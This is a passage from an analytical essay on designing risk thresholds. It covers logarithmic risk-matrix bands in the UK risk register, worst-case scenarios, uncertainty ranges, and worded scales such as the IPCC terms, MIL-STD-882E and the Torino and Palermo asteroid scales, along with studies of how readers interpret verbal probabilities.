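However, the likelihood of an accident or natural hazard covers five years, while that of a terrorist or cyber attack covers two, because malicious threats change faster. A 5% chance is about 1% a year over five years and about 2.5% a year over two. An attack is therefore more likely in any one year than a flood with the same percentage in the register, although the government says that the common scale allows "like-for-like comparison".

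### Adding levels and multiplying them

The cells on each diagonal of the table have the same upper limit. A risk at likelihood level 4 and severity level 1 has at most 25% × 8 = 2 expected deaths. A risk at levels 3 and 2 has at most 5% × 40 = 2. The levels add up to 5 in both cases. For likelihood level L and severity level S, neither above 4, the upper limit is:

$$0.002 \times 5^{L-1} \times 8 \times 5^{S-1} = 0.016 \times 5^{L+S-2}$$

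The limit depends only on the sum of the two levels. Each level is in effect a logarithm, so adding the levels is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

Many assessors multiply the levels instead, which scores the first risk 4 (4 × 1) and the second 6 (3 × 2), although their upper limits are the same. Multiplication also gives 4 for a risk at levels 2 and 2, whose upper limit of 0.4 expected deaths is a fifth of the first risk's. This kind of misranking has made risk matrices controversial. IEC 31010's advice against arithmetic on ordinal scales is sound when the numbers only label verbal steps, but levels that stand for equal ratios can safely be added.

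Addition fails if one scale rises faster than the other. The register's bands for economic cost are millions, tens of millions, hundreds of millions and billions of pounds, so they rise tenfold. At levels 4 and 1, the expected cost is at most 25% × £10 million = £2.5 million. At levels 1 and 4, it is at most 0.2% × £10 billion = £20 million, although the sum is again 5. An assessor would have to give more weight to each step in cost than to each step in likelihood:

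$$\text{score} = L \ln 5 + S \ln 10$$

The register also combines scores for seven kinds of impact, including damage to essential services and the environment, into one severity level. A risk can therefore be "moderate" without killing 41 people, so the figures in the table apply only if the severity level comes from the death toll.

### Which flood?

A flood can kill nobody or thousands of people, so an assessor has to decide which flood to rate before choosing a band. The register rates a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after the government has excluded highly unlikely ones. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), using such a scenario for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. The scenario has to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence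 reports or historical precedent. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. The register rates its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact as catastrophic.

The choice of scenario can greatly change where a risk falls on the matrix. The imaginary chemical site from the last section has three possible accidents, and an official could consider any of them the reasonable one.

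| Worst case chosen | Chance in five years of at least this many deaths | Likelihood level | Severity level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire, 1 death | 2.7% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Large fire, 10 deaths | 0.27% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Explosion, 100 deaths | 0.025% | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The sum stays at 4 because each larger accident on this site is roughly ten times rarer and ten times deadlier than the one before. For a hazard whose expected harm comes mostly from rare disasters, such as a pandemic, a milder scenario would lower the sum. A threshold that uses reasonable worst cases should therefore define "reasonable" with a number, so that an operator can't pass by choosing a convenient scenario. It could, for example, require assessors to rate the deadliest outcome that has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in five years.

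Rating one scenario also leaves out harm that builds up steadily. The UK Government's 2023 register puts deaths from antimicrobial resistance at 7,600 a year in the UK, or 38,000 over five years. If this were a single event, it would be in the top fatality band with near-certain likelihood. But the register covers only acute emergencies, and the government analyses chronic risks such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance separately. According to the 2025 edition, traditional assessments of probability and impact are less effective for systemic, enduring risks.

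### Uncertainty wider than a band

A single band can understate the uncertainty in an estimate. The 2025 register therefore plots each risk as a dot with lines that show the uncertainty and can extend across several bands. It also gives confidence ratings based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside events that could change the result.

The lines can span wide ranges. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition puts the likelihood of a new risk, a digital outage, between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. If the impact levels referred to deaths, the range would run from 0.4 expected deaths to more than 250, over 600 times as many. This may well be an honest account of what officials know, but almost any threshold would fall inside that range.

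The register gives weaker support to the argument that ranges are needed when assessors can't produce a number, because departments first estimate a percentage and then convert it into a level. For accidents and natural hazards, they base the percentage on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they reach it by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. The bands mainly help people compare and display risks that have already been estimated. An official applying a threshold would do better to use the original percentage, along with its uncertainty.

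Secrecy is another reason for publishing levels. The government groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores, which reveals less about each one. But averaging levels is much less reliable than adding a risk's likelihood level to its severity level. Suppose a group contains two independent attacks, one with a 0.45% chance (level 2) and one with an 11% chance (level 4). Their average is level 3 (1–5%), but the chance that at least one happens is over 11%.

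### How to build the bands

Equal ratios are the basic rule, and they also determine how many bands a scale needs. To cover everything from a to b with n bands, each band has to span a factor of:

$$r = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/n}$$

A severity scale for global catastrophes might run from one death to about 8 billion. With six bands, each would span a factor of about 45. Fivefold bands like those in the register would be much more informative, but the scale would need 15 of them, and assessors might struggle to tell level 9 from level 10. To help assessors, Wisakanto and colleagues provide concrete reference examples for their severity levels, which cover deaths and injuries, economic damage and environmental damage.

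A designer could use fewer levels by letting the ratio between band limits grow, with bands that end at 10, 100, 10,000 and 10 million deaths. But severity levels could then no longer be added to likelihood levels. The limit would rise a hundredfold from the second band to the third and a thousandfold from the third to the fourth, so no fixed number of steps in likelihood would balance one step in severity.

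The bands should also meet without overlapping. In the 2025 register, the first two casualty bands are 1–18 and 17–80, so an accident with 18 casualties belongs to both, and one with exactly 400 also belongs to two levels. These overlaps are probably mistakes and hardly matter in a planning document, but they would cause legal disputes if one of those edges were a legal limit.

If a threshold limits likelihood alone, the designer can put the edge of a band exactly on it. A limit on expected harm is harder to fit because it cuts diagonally across the matrix. Suppose the law allowed 2 expected deaths per assessment period, a limit the register itself does not set. The ten cells whose levels add up to 5 or less would pass, and the ten whose levels add up to 7 or more would be at or above the limit. Risks in the five cells whose levels add up to 6 could fall on either side, so they would need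 finer estimates.

This is the best result that fivefold bands can give. A limit of 3 would leave the cells that add up to 7 undecided too, so nine of the 25 cells would need more work. A designer who knows the limit in advance should therefore set the bands so that the corners of cells fall on it. Raman and colleagues recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. A margin is easy to add on this scale, because lowering the permitted sum by one makes the limit five times stricter.

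Analysts sometimes need a single figure to represent a band, for example to rank projects or add up a budget. The arithmetic midpoint of 1–5% is 3%, which is three times the lower edge. The geometric midpoint, the square root of 1% × 5%, is 2.2%, which is within a factor of 2.2 of every value in the band. If both axes use geometric midpoints, the greatest possible error for a whole cell is a factor of 5.

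Geometric midpoints make totals slightly too low, however. If the risks in a band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average is:

$$\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}$$

If risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average risk in a 1–5% band is 2.5%, about 11% above the geometric midpoint. For a tenfold band, the average is 24% above it. Someone adding up hundreds of risks should use this average. Someone checking a risk against a limit should usually use the upper edge, because a risk that passes there passes anywhere in the band. Some acceptable risks will fail this check, including a few whose expected harm is nearly 25 times lower than the figure used.

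**Estimates that straddle two bands.** The imaginary dam from the first section has an estimated 0.2% chance of failing each year, or 0.996% over five years. This puts it at level 2, just below the 1% boundary with level 3. An estimate of 0.21% a year would have put it at level 3. The engineers' uncertainty range, 0.05% to 0.8% a year or 0.25% to 3.9% over five years, covers most of both bands.

The engineers could record both bands, as the register's lines do, or divide their confidence between them. If they put 60% on the lower band and 40% on the higher one, the overall probability lies between 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.52% and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The dam would pass a limit of 5% whichever band is right. With a limit of 1%, the engineers would need a finer estimate or a tie-breaking rule, such as always using the higher band. The regulator should set that rule before anyone assesses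 the dam, because the owner will always have a reason to prefer the lower band.

The register's highest fatality band has no upper end, so the dam, which would kill 20,000 people, is at the same level as an accident that kills 1,001. A new disease that infected half the UK's population and killed one in a hundred of those infected would kill about 350,000 people, and it would also be at level 5. If the scale continued in fivefold steps, the dam would be at level 6 and the disease at level 8. An open band may not bother emergency planners, who know that all three are catastrophes, but it is a serious flaw in a threshold because nobody can calculate the most harm that a risk in it might do. Designers can fix this by adding levels up to a natural maximum, such as the population of the country or the world.

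### Ranges in long chains

Ranges become much less useful when an analyst has to multiply many of them. Wisakanto and colleagues, like others who practice probabilistic risk assessment, estimate each step of a scenario separately. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and the analyst gives each one a probability range whose upper end is ten times its lower end. Multiplying the lower ends together, and then the upper ends, gives a range for the whole scenario that spans a factor of 100,000.

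That range is valid but wider than the assessor's knowledge justifies, because the five true values are unlikely to all be at the top of their bands. If the values are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the result has a 90% chance of falling within a range of about 130-fold. This narrower range is much more useful, but the assessor can only get it by assuming a probability distribution within each band, which is close to the fully quantitative method that Kaplan and Garrick recommend. Using the upper edge at every step would be simpler and more cautious, but it could overstate the probability of the disaster by a factor of up to 100,000. Bands therefore work best for scenarios with one or two uncertain quantities. For a long chain, the assessor should keep a distribution for each step and convert only the final result into a band.

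## The case for categories and words

Numbers and ranges both require someone to estimate a quantity. Defenders of words argue that some harms have no agreed unit, and that some likelihoods have no data or model behind them. They also say that a number looks equally reliable whether its basis is strong or weak. People who must act on a risk, or consent to it, can discuss a described category without knowing probability theory, they argue. Most propose using words alongside numbers, or until someone can produce a useful estimate.

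### Harms with no unit

Suppose a city uses software to look for benefit fraud, and the software wrongly flags 500 people. Fifty of them each lose £800, a month's payments, before officials correct the mistake. An analyst can count the people and add up the losses, which come to £40,000. That total leaves out the accusation itself, the lack of a hearing, and any discrimination in whom the software flagged. Even if the city repaid the money with interest, most people would still think it had wronged all 500.

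*Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) collects real cases of AI uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It defines harm as interference with a fundamental right, which fits this intuition. Harm in this sense doesn't depend on anybody losing money, but it is hard to place on a scale, because lawyers usually ask whether an authority has respected or violated a right, while risk assessors ask how likely and how severe a harm is.

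An assessor who describes severity in words can at least record the features that matter. A "serious" interference might be one that officials cannot reverse, that affects children, or that leaves the victim no way to appeal. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Rotolo, Ferrigno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative framework for the AI Act that is meant to cover both legal compliance and the protection of rights.

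The city could instead put a price on each wrongful accusation, perhaps based on what courts award in compensation. But it could then treat the price as a fee and keep accusing innocent people as long as the software saved more money than the accusations cost. Rights exist partly to forbid that trade-off. Koessler and colleagues point out that every test of acceptable risk reflects an ethical view, and that risk thresholds are based mostly on utility. They also show that numerical thresholds can reflect other principles. For instance, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

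These assessments are still difficult when they use words. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, users and experts for a 2025 report and found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. The argument for words also applies only to severity. The city can and should still estimate likelihood as a number, for example that its software wrongly flags one claimant in 200.

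### Likelihoods with no basis

In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that experts too often present incomplete knowledge as if it were measurable risk. He distinguishes four states of knowledge. Under risk, experts can estimate the outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, a term he takes from the economist Frank Knight, they cannot measure the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they disagree about how to frame the options or what counts as a harm. Under ignorance, "we don't know what we don't know".

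Stirling accepts the use of probabilities for road and airline safety, consumer products in normal use and familiar diseases. His examples of ignorance include the halogenated hydrocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. These chemicals seemed inert and benign, so at first nobody formally listed the damage as a possible risk. An estimate of expected harm would have left it out, and so would a worded assessment, unless that assessment included the views of the dissenters who gave the early warnings.

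His best evidence comes from a field where numbers are well established. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. The results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that a minister could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want.

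This is a good argument against trusting one study, but only partly an argument for words. Stirling finds the same fault in qualitative advice when a committee spends hours negotiating a single phrase. He would rather have experts set out each reasonable interpretation and its assumptions, as members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee do when they disagree. One method he recommends, multicriteria mapping, uses numerical scores and weights to show how the ranking of options changes with how each expert frames the problem. When he used this method to study genetically modified crops, civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in practice, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

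A threshold is harder to combine with this kind of advice, because an activity has to pass or fail. Stirling took part in a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops that set out gaps in knowledge and disagreements among scientists. Its result was described as "neither a red nor a green light". A regulator could still use such a review with a rule fixed beforehand. The activity would go ahead if the optimistic and pessimistic assessments both met the limit, and stop if both exceeded it. If only the pessimistic assessment exceeded the limit, the activity could be stopped until somebody produced better evidence.

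### The strength of the knowledge

The imaginary dam's 0.2% a year gives no sign of how good the evidence for it is. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, express this problem in notation. Every probability of an event A depends on background knowledge K, and two very different bodies of knowledge can give the same figure:

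$$P(A \mid K_1) = P(A \mid K_2)$$

One probability might be based on reliable models, plenty of data and agreement among experts, while another is based on strong assumptions and little else. Flage and colleagues therefore want analysts to report each probability along with the knowledge behind it.

Some statisticians reply that "probability is perfect" and that any imprecision comes from how analysts elicit it. Flage and colleagues think this is defensible when the same person makes the estimate and the decision, because she knows how good her evidence is. But engineers usually make the estimate, and a minister or a board makes the decision. Attaching a distribution to the estimate, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend, helps a lot, but the distribution also depends on assumptions.

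Suppose an engineer puts the yearly chance of a valve failure at 1 in 10 million, assuming that the maintenance crew keeps to its schedule. If there is a 1% chance that the crew doesn't, and the chance of failure is then 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the reported figure. An analyst can make this correction once somebody has questioned the assumption, so a written description of the knowledge behind the estimate is most useful for exposing assumptions that nobody has questioned yet.

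Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, lists things to check:

- whether the assumptions are reasonable
- how much reliable data there is
- whether experts from different schools agree
- how well they understand the phenomena
- how thoroughly anyone has examined the knowledge itself

He then applies the idea to a limit, and considers food safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. An additive whose tiny estimated risk is based on one short study would fail the second condition. Describing the strength of knowledge seems to be the most useful role for words in a threshold, because it stops an operator from passing with only a confident guess.

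Aven holds that an assessor can always assign a probability as a degree of belief, even when knowledge is weak. Security analysts often disagree. In *Probabilities and background knowledge as a tool to reflect uncertainties*, Aven (2013) describes how they commonly avoid probabilities and instead judge attackers' intentions and capacities, as the Norwegian Police Security Service does with its worded threat levels. But a police chief who can guard only three of ten sites has to decide which attacks are more likely, whatever she calls that judgement.

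### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has the most developed system for separating likelihood from strength of knowledge. Its Fourth Assessment Report still attached odds to levels of confidence, so "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) kept numbers for the likelihood terms but removed them from the confidence levels, and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

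| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

This is a semi-quantitative scale with words as labels. Its ranges are nested, unlike the bands in the British risk register, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". The boundaries of the ranges are deliberately fuzzy. Psychologists have tested whether readers interpret the terms as the table defines them.

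Confidence is qualitative and has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, then the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, so authors have to explain their reasoning in what the guidance calls a traceable account.

Authors may state a likelihood only when they know enough. The guidance sets out six cases.

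| What the authors can establish about a quantity | What they should report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because it is ambiguous or the processes are poorly known | Evidence and agreement, with no level of confidence |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
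| A probability | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, again with high or very high confidence |

Climate scientists who have no idea whether a region will get wetter should not write that more rain is "about as likely as not", because readers could mistake this for a well-founded estimate of 50%. They should say instead that the evidence is limited and agreement is low. When scientists can give a full distribution or an exact range, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to likelihood words. The IPCC's practice therefore supports using words mainly where scientists can't give numbers.

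The rule has a drawback for anyone setting thresholds, because a poorly understood catastrophe may get no likelihood at all, although it is the outcome a risk manager would most like a figure for. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe such extremes in words if they can't quantify them, but a numerical limit can't be applied without a number. A regulator who borrowed the panel's rule would have to decide how to treat risks that have no figure, or the limit would not cover the least understood ones.

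### Who must accept a military risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E, applies worded categories to weapons, vehicles and other equipment. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended version. In the 2012 text, an assessor first places each hazard in a severity category, and any one of three kinds of loss is enough to qualify a hazard for a category.

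| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1–10 million |
| Marginal | Injury costing at least one work day | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury costing no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

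The assessor then chooses a probability level and reads off the risk.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
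| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that assessors may assume it won't occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to this level, so a hazard that could kill somebody cannot rate as low unless designers remove it.

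Under the standard, representative data on how often a mishap occurs are generally preferable to descriptions, and "improbable" means less than one in a million. Without such data, the standard calls reliance on the descriptions "necessary and appropriate". This is practical because new equipment often has no accident record. The standard also describes each level for a whole fleet. If a mishap is "remote" for one vehicle, the army can reasonably expect it to happen somewhere in the fleet.

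The rating determines who has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the acquisition policy that accompanied the standard, a program manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks to the acquisition executive of the whole service or agency. For serious and high risks, an equally senior representative of the equipment's users also had to agree formally. This comes close to consent by proxy. A users' representative can probably question a hazard described in words more easily than a calculated frequency.

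None of these levels forbids anything. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so it specifies in advance only who will decide. It also gives program managers a reason to choose milder words. If a fault in a new vehicle's fire extinguisher could kill a crew member, a program manager who calls the fault "improbable" can accept the risk alone, while calling it "remote" sends the decision to a more senior official and requires the users' concurrence.

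### An asteroid on two scales

Astronomers using telescopes in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. They rated it on two scales, one for the public and one for astronomers.

The public scale, the Torino scale, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. According to Adler (2005), astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created it in 1999 and revised it in 2005 in the hope of informing people without alarming them needlessly. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) described level 3, where it placed 2024 YR4, as a close encounter that warrants attention from astronomers and the public. These descriptions are based on numerical criteria, so a rating of 3 means at least a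 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction.

Specialists use the Palermo scale, which Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans and their co-authors proposed in 2002 for comparing the many possible impacts that surveys were turning up. It compares the asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object of at least the same energy hits the Earth first:

$$PS = \log_{10}\frac{P}{f_B\,T}, \qquad f_B = 0.03\,E^{-4/5}$$

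P is the probability of impact, T the number of years until it would happen, E the energy in megatons of TNT, and f_B the yearly background frequency. A value of 0 means the asteroid's risk equals the background risk. Each step of 1 is a factor of ten, so −2 means 1% of the background risk.

Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* put the energy at about 8 megatons. The background frequency is then 0.03 × 8^(−4/5), or 0.0057 a year. On 18 February 2025, with 7.84 years to go and a probability of 3.1%, the result was:

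$$PS = \log_{10}\frac{0.031}{0.0057 \times 7.84} \approx -0.16$$

The probabilities below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) and ESA's earlier announcement. The Palermo values are calculated from the formula, using NASA's probability where there is one.

| Date in 2025 | NASA | ESA | Torino level | Palermo value |
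|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | – | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | about 1.4% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | – | 1 | −1.2 |
| By 25 February | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0 | −3.0 |

ESA explains that the rise to 3.1% followed a familiar pattern. In a simplified picture, the asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line through space that includes the Earth. The chance of a hit is the Earth's diameter, 12,742 km, divided by the length of the line. A line of about 1.06 million km gives a chance of 1.2%. If better measurements shorten the line to 411,000 km and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once further measurements show that the line misses the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. The 3.1% was a reasonable estimate given the evidence at the time, and an asteroid with those odds will miss about 97 times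 out of 100.

The asteroid's Torino rating stayed at 3 while its percentage chance of impact more than doubled and then halved. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* reports that level 3 also means scientists expect further observations to bring the chance down to zero. When the odds dropped below 1%, the asteroid moved to level 1, which means "no cause for public attention or public concern". People who followed only the category therefore got a stable and accurate message, but many followed the percentage because it was in the headlines.

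The stability comes with a loss of detail. Level 3 covers everything from a 1% chance to just short of a certain hit, and somebody planning a mission to deflect the asteroid would need to know where in that range the probability fell. On the Palermo scale, 2024 YR4 peaked at about 70% of the background risk. New Space Economy gives the usual reading of Palermo values between −2 and 0, which is that they call for careful monitoring. Specialists can also combine the risks of several asteroids on the Palermo scale, which they can't do with Torino levels. They convert the values back from logarithms and add them, so two asteroids at −1, each with 10% of the background risk, together have 20%, or about −0.7.

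A percentage alone would have misled people about severity as well. In February 2025, ESA announced that 2024 YR4's impact probability had passed the 2.7% once given for Apophis, a much larger asteroid discovered in 2004. But Apophis had reached level 4 on the Torino scale and 1.10 on the Palermo scale, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, because an impact would have been far more destructive. Both scales correctly ranked Apophis higher, Torino in words and Palermo in numbers.

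The Palermo value also shows how a number can have a weak basis that readers can't see. Its formula implies an impact of at least 8 megatons every 176 years, whereas ESA wrote that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits the Earth every few thousand years. If the true interval is 3,000 years, the peak value rises from −0.16 to +1.1, which means 2024 YR4 was about 12 times as threatening as the background. Specialists can still use the scale to rank asteroids, since it applies the same formula to all of them, but −0.16 is a poor guide to whether anyone should have worried.

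### Screening and final limits

Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators hardly ever set thresholds purely in words, which is the main weakness in the case for words. Even the term "extremely improbable" in American aviation law is tied to a number, and the Torino scale works largely because its levels also have numerical criteria.

Defenders of worded scales can reply that words are better suited to screening and deliberation than to final limits. Suppose an operator has 300 hazards and a full numerical analysis of each takes two months, or 50 years in total. If a worded screen picks out the 30 that look worst, the work shrinks to five years. Including a harmless hazard by mistake wastes two months, but if the screen drops a dangerous one, nobody calculates its risk. Assessors should therefore send any hazard they understand poorly for full analysis, even if they think it is unlikely.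 This reply offers little support to AI developers who use worded ratings to decide whether to release a model, since that is a final decision.

In deliberation, words can describe what the people at risk want to discuss. Residents below the imaginary dam may care how much warning they would get, whether the children at the school could reach high ground, and whether anyone could live in the town again. A probability of 0.2% a year and a toll of 20,000 deaths don't tell them any of this. Regulators can take such concerns into account in a numerical limit by consulting the public before they set it. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators did this. But residents need the number as well as the description, because their agreement to live with an "unlikely" failure means little if they imagine a chance of one in a million while the engineers mean one in 500.

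## Whether people understand likelihood words alike

A worded limit works only if the person who assesses a risk and the person who applies the limit mean the same thing by the word. Suppose the directors of a chemical company will accept the risk of a fatal accident only if one is "very unlikely" in any one year. An engineer who puts the chance at 15%, and considers that "very unlikely", can report that the plant meets the limit, although the directors had 1% in mind. People who favour words argue that an organisation can define them in writing, and that professionals who use them every day come to understand each other. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried written definitions, and psychologists have measured how well they work.

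### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

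Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the words for likelihood. They started with 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. On their second attempt, they started with the odds and used only five grades.

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
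| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

If they had used this table in 1951, Kent would have had to write "probable" and his most sceptical colleague "probably not", so they would have discovered their disagreement before the estimate went out. The table would have helped them in this way even if readers never learned it. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The climate panel's rule against stating a likelihood without enough knowledge has a similar purpose.

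Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets" and himself one of the "mathematicians". The poets thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and they liked phrases such as "may well" because these hint at odds that the evidence can't support. Their best point was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully a writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this and deplored it. He gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary or to have the table printed in the back of every estimate.

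In a survey reported in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts and policy officers agreed fairly well on the odds they attached to some simple words, but less well on other common phrases. For "unlikely", the most frequent answer in both groups was 20%, and about 80% of people were within ten points of it. For "serious possibility", the most frequent answers were 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's figure. However, ten points is a wide margin at the bottom of the scale. Most people were within ten points of 10% for "some slight chance", so their answers could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and a risk limit is usually in the lowest part of that range.

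### Readers of the climate panel's reports

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the climate panel's likelihood terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated what probability the panel's scientists meant. One group saw only the words, and a second could open the official table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

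A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", which officially means at least 90%, to mean less than 70%. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "very unlikely" (officially at most 10%) and "unlikely" (officially at most 33%). With ranges in the text, the medians fell to 17% and 24%. Without ranges, 64% of the volunteers gave numbers that reversed the official order of at least one pair of terms, and with ranges 50% still did. This counts against a common defence of worded scales, that words at least rank risks correctly.

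Some of the confusion may have come from how the sentences were worded. To test each term equally often, the researchers rewrote four of the sentences, and several became double negatives. One says it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number for "very unlikely".

Budescu's group later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. Half of the participants could consult the table, and half saw the official range beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. People were least accurate with the extreme terms. With only the table, 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" and 19% for "very likely" fell inside the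 official range. Printing the range beside each term raised these shares to 32% and 37%.

American intelligence agencies have an official vocabulary for likelihood, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), with seven terms whose ranges do not overlap. For example, "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed eight statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants saw the words alone, with a link to the table of official ranges, with a range that popped up under the mouse, or with the range in brackets. The pop-up did about as well as the link, with 65% of best estimates falling inside the official range.

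The table below shows the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range in four experiments, including a 2012 survey by Budescu's group that Wintle and colleagues cite.

| Experiment | Words alone | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate terms, Illinois, 2009 | 47% (pooled with the next group) | 47% (pooled) | 59% |
| Climate terms, US survey, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
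| Climate terms, 25 samples, 2014 | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| ICD 203 terms, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

A table of definitions barely helps, mostly because people don't look at it. In the 2014 experiment, they opened it about one time in eight. In the 2019 experiment, just under half opened it at all, and those who did consulted it for an average of two of the eight statements. Most organisations that define their likelihood words put the definitions in this sort of table, at the front or back of a long document.

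Random numbers between 0 and 100 would fall inside the official ranges for the four climate terms in the 2014 experiment 22% of the time, since the ranges cover 10, 33, 34 and 10 points. The group with the table scored only 27%, but their answers weren't random. They leaned towards the middle, so a reader who took "very likely" to mean 80% counted as wrong, just like one who took it to mean 20%. The higher scores for ICD 203 partly reflect its wider ranges at the extremes. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 15% is right under the intelligence standard and wrong under the climate panel's.

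Readers who lean towards 50% will overestimate a risk that an assessor correctly calls "very unlikely", but an assessor with the same tendency can let through a risk that exceeds the intended limit. An engineer who thinks "very unlikely" includes 17% will use it for a 17% risk, which will then pass a limit that its designers meant to set at 10%. None of these experiments tested writers and readers together. If a writer and a reader each had the 59% chance of using the official meaning that Wintle and colleagues found for words alone, and did so independently, both would use it only 35% of the time. If each had an 82% chance, both would use it 67% of the time.

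### Can a fixed vocabulary work?

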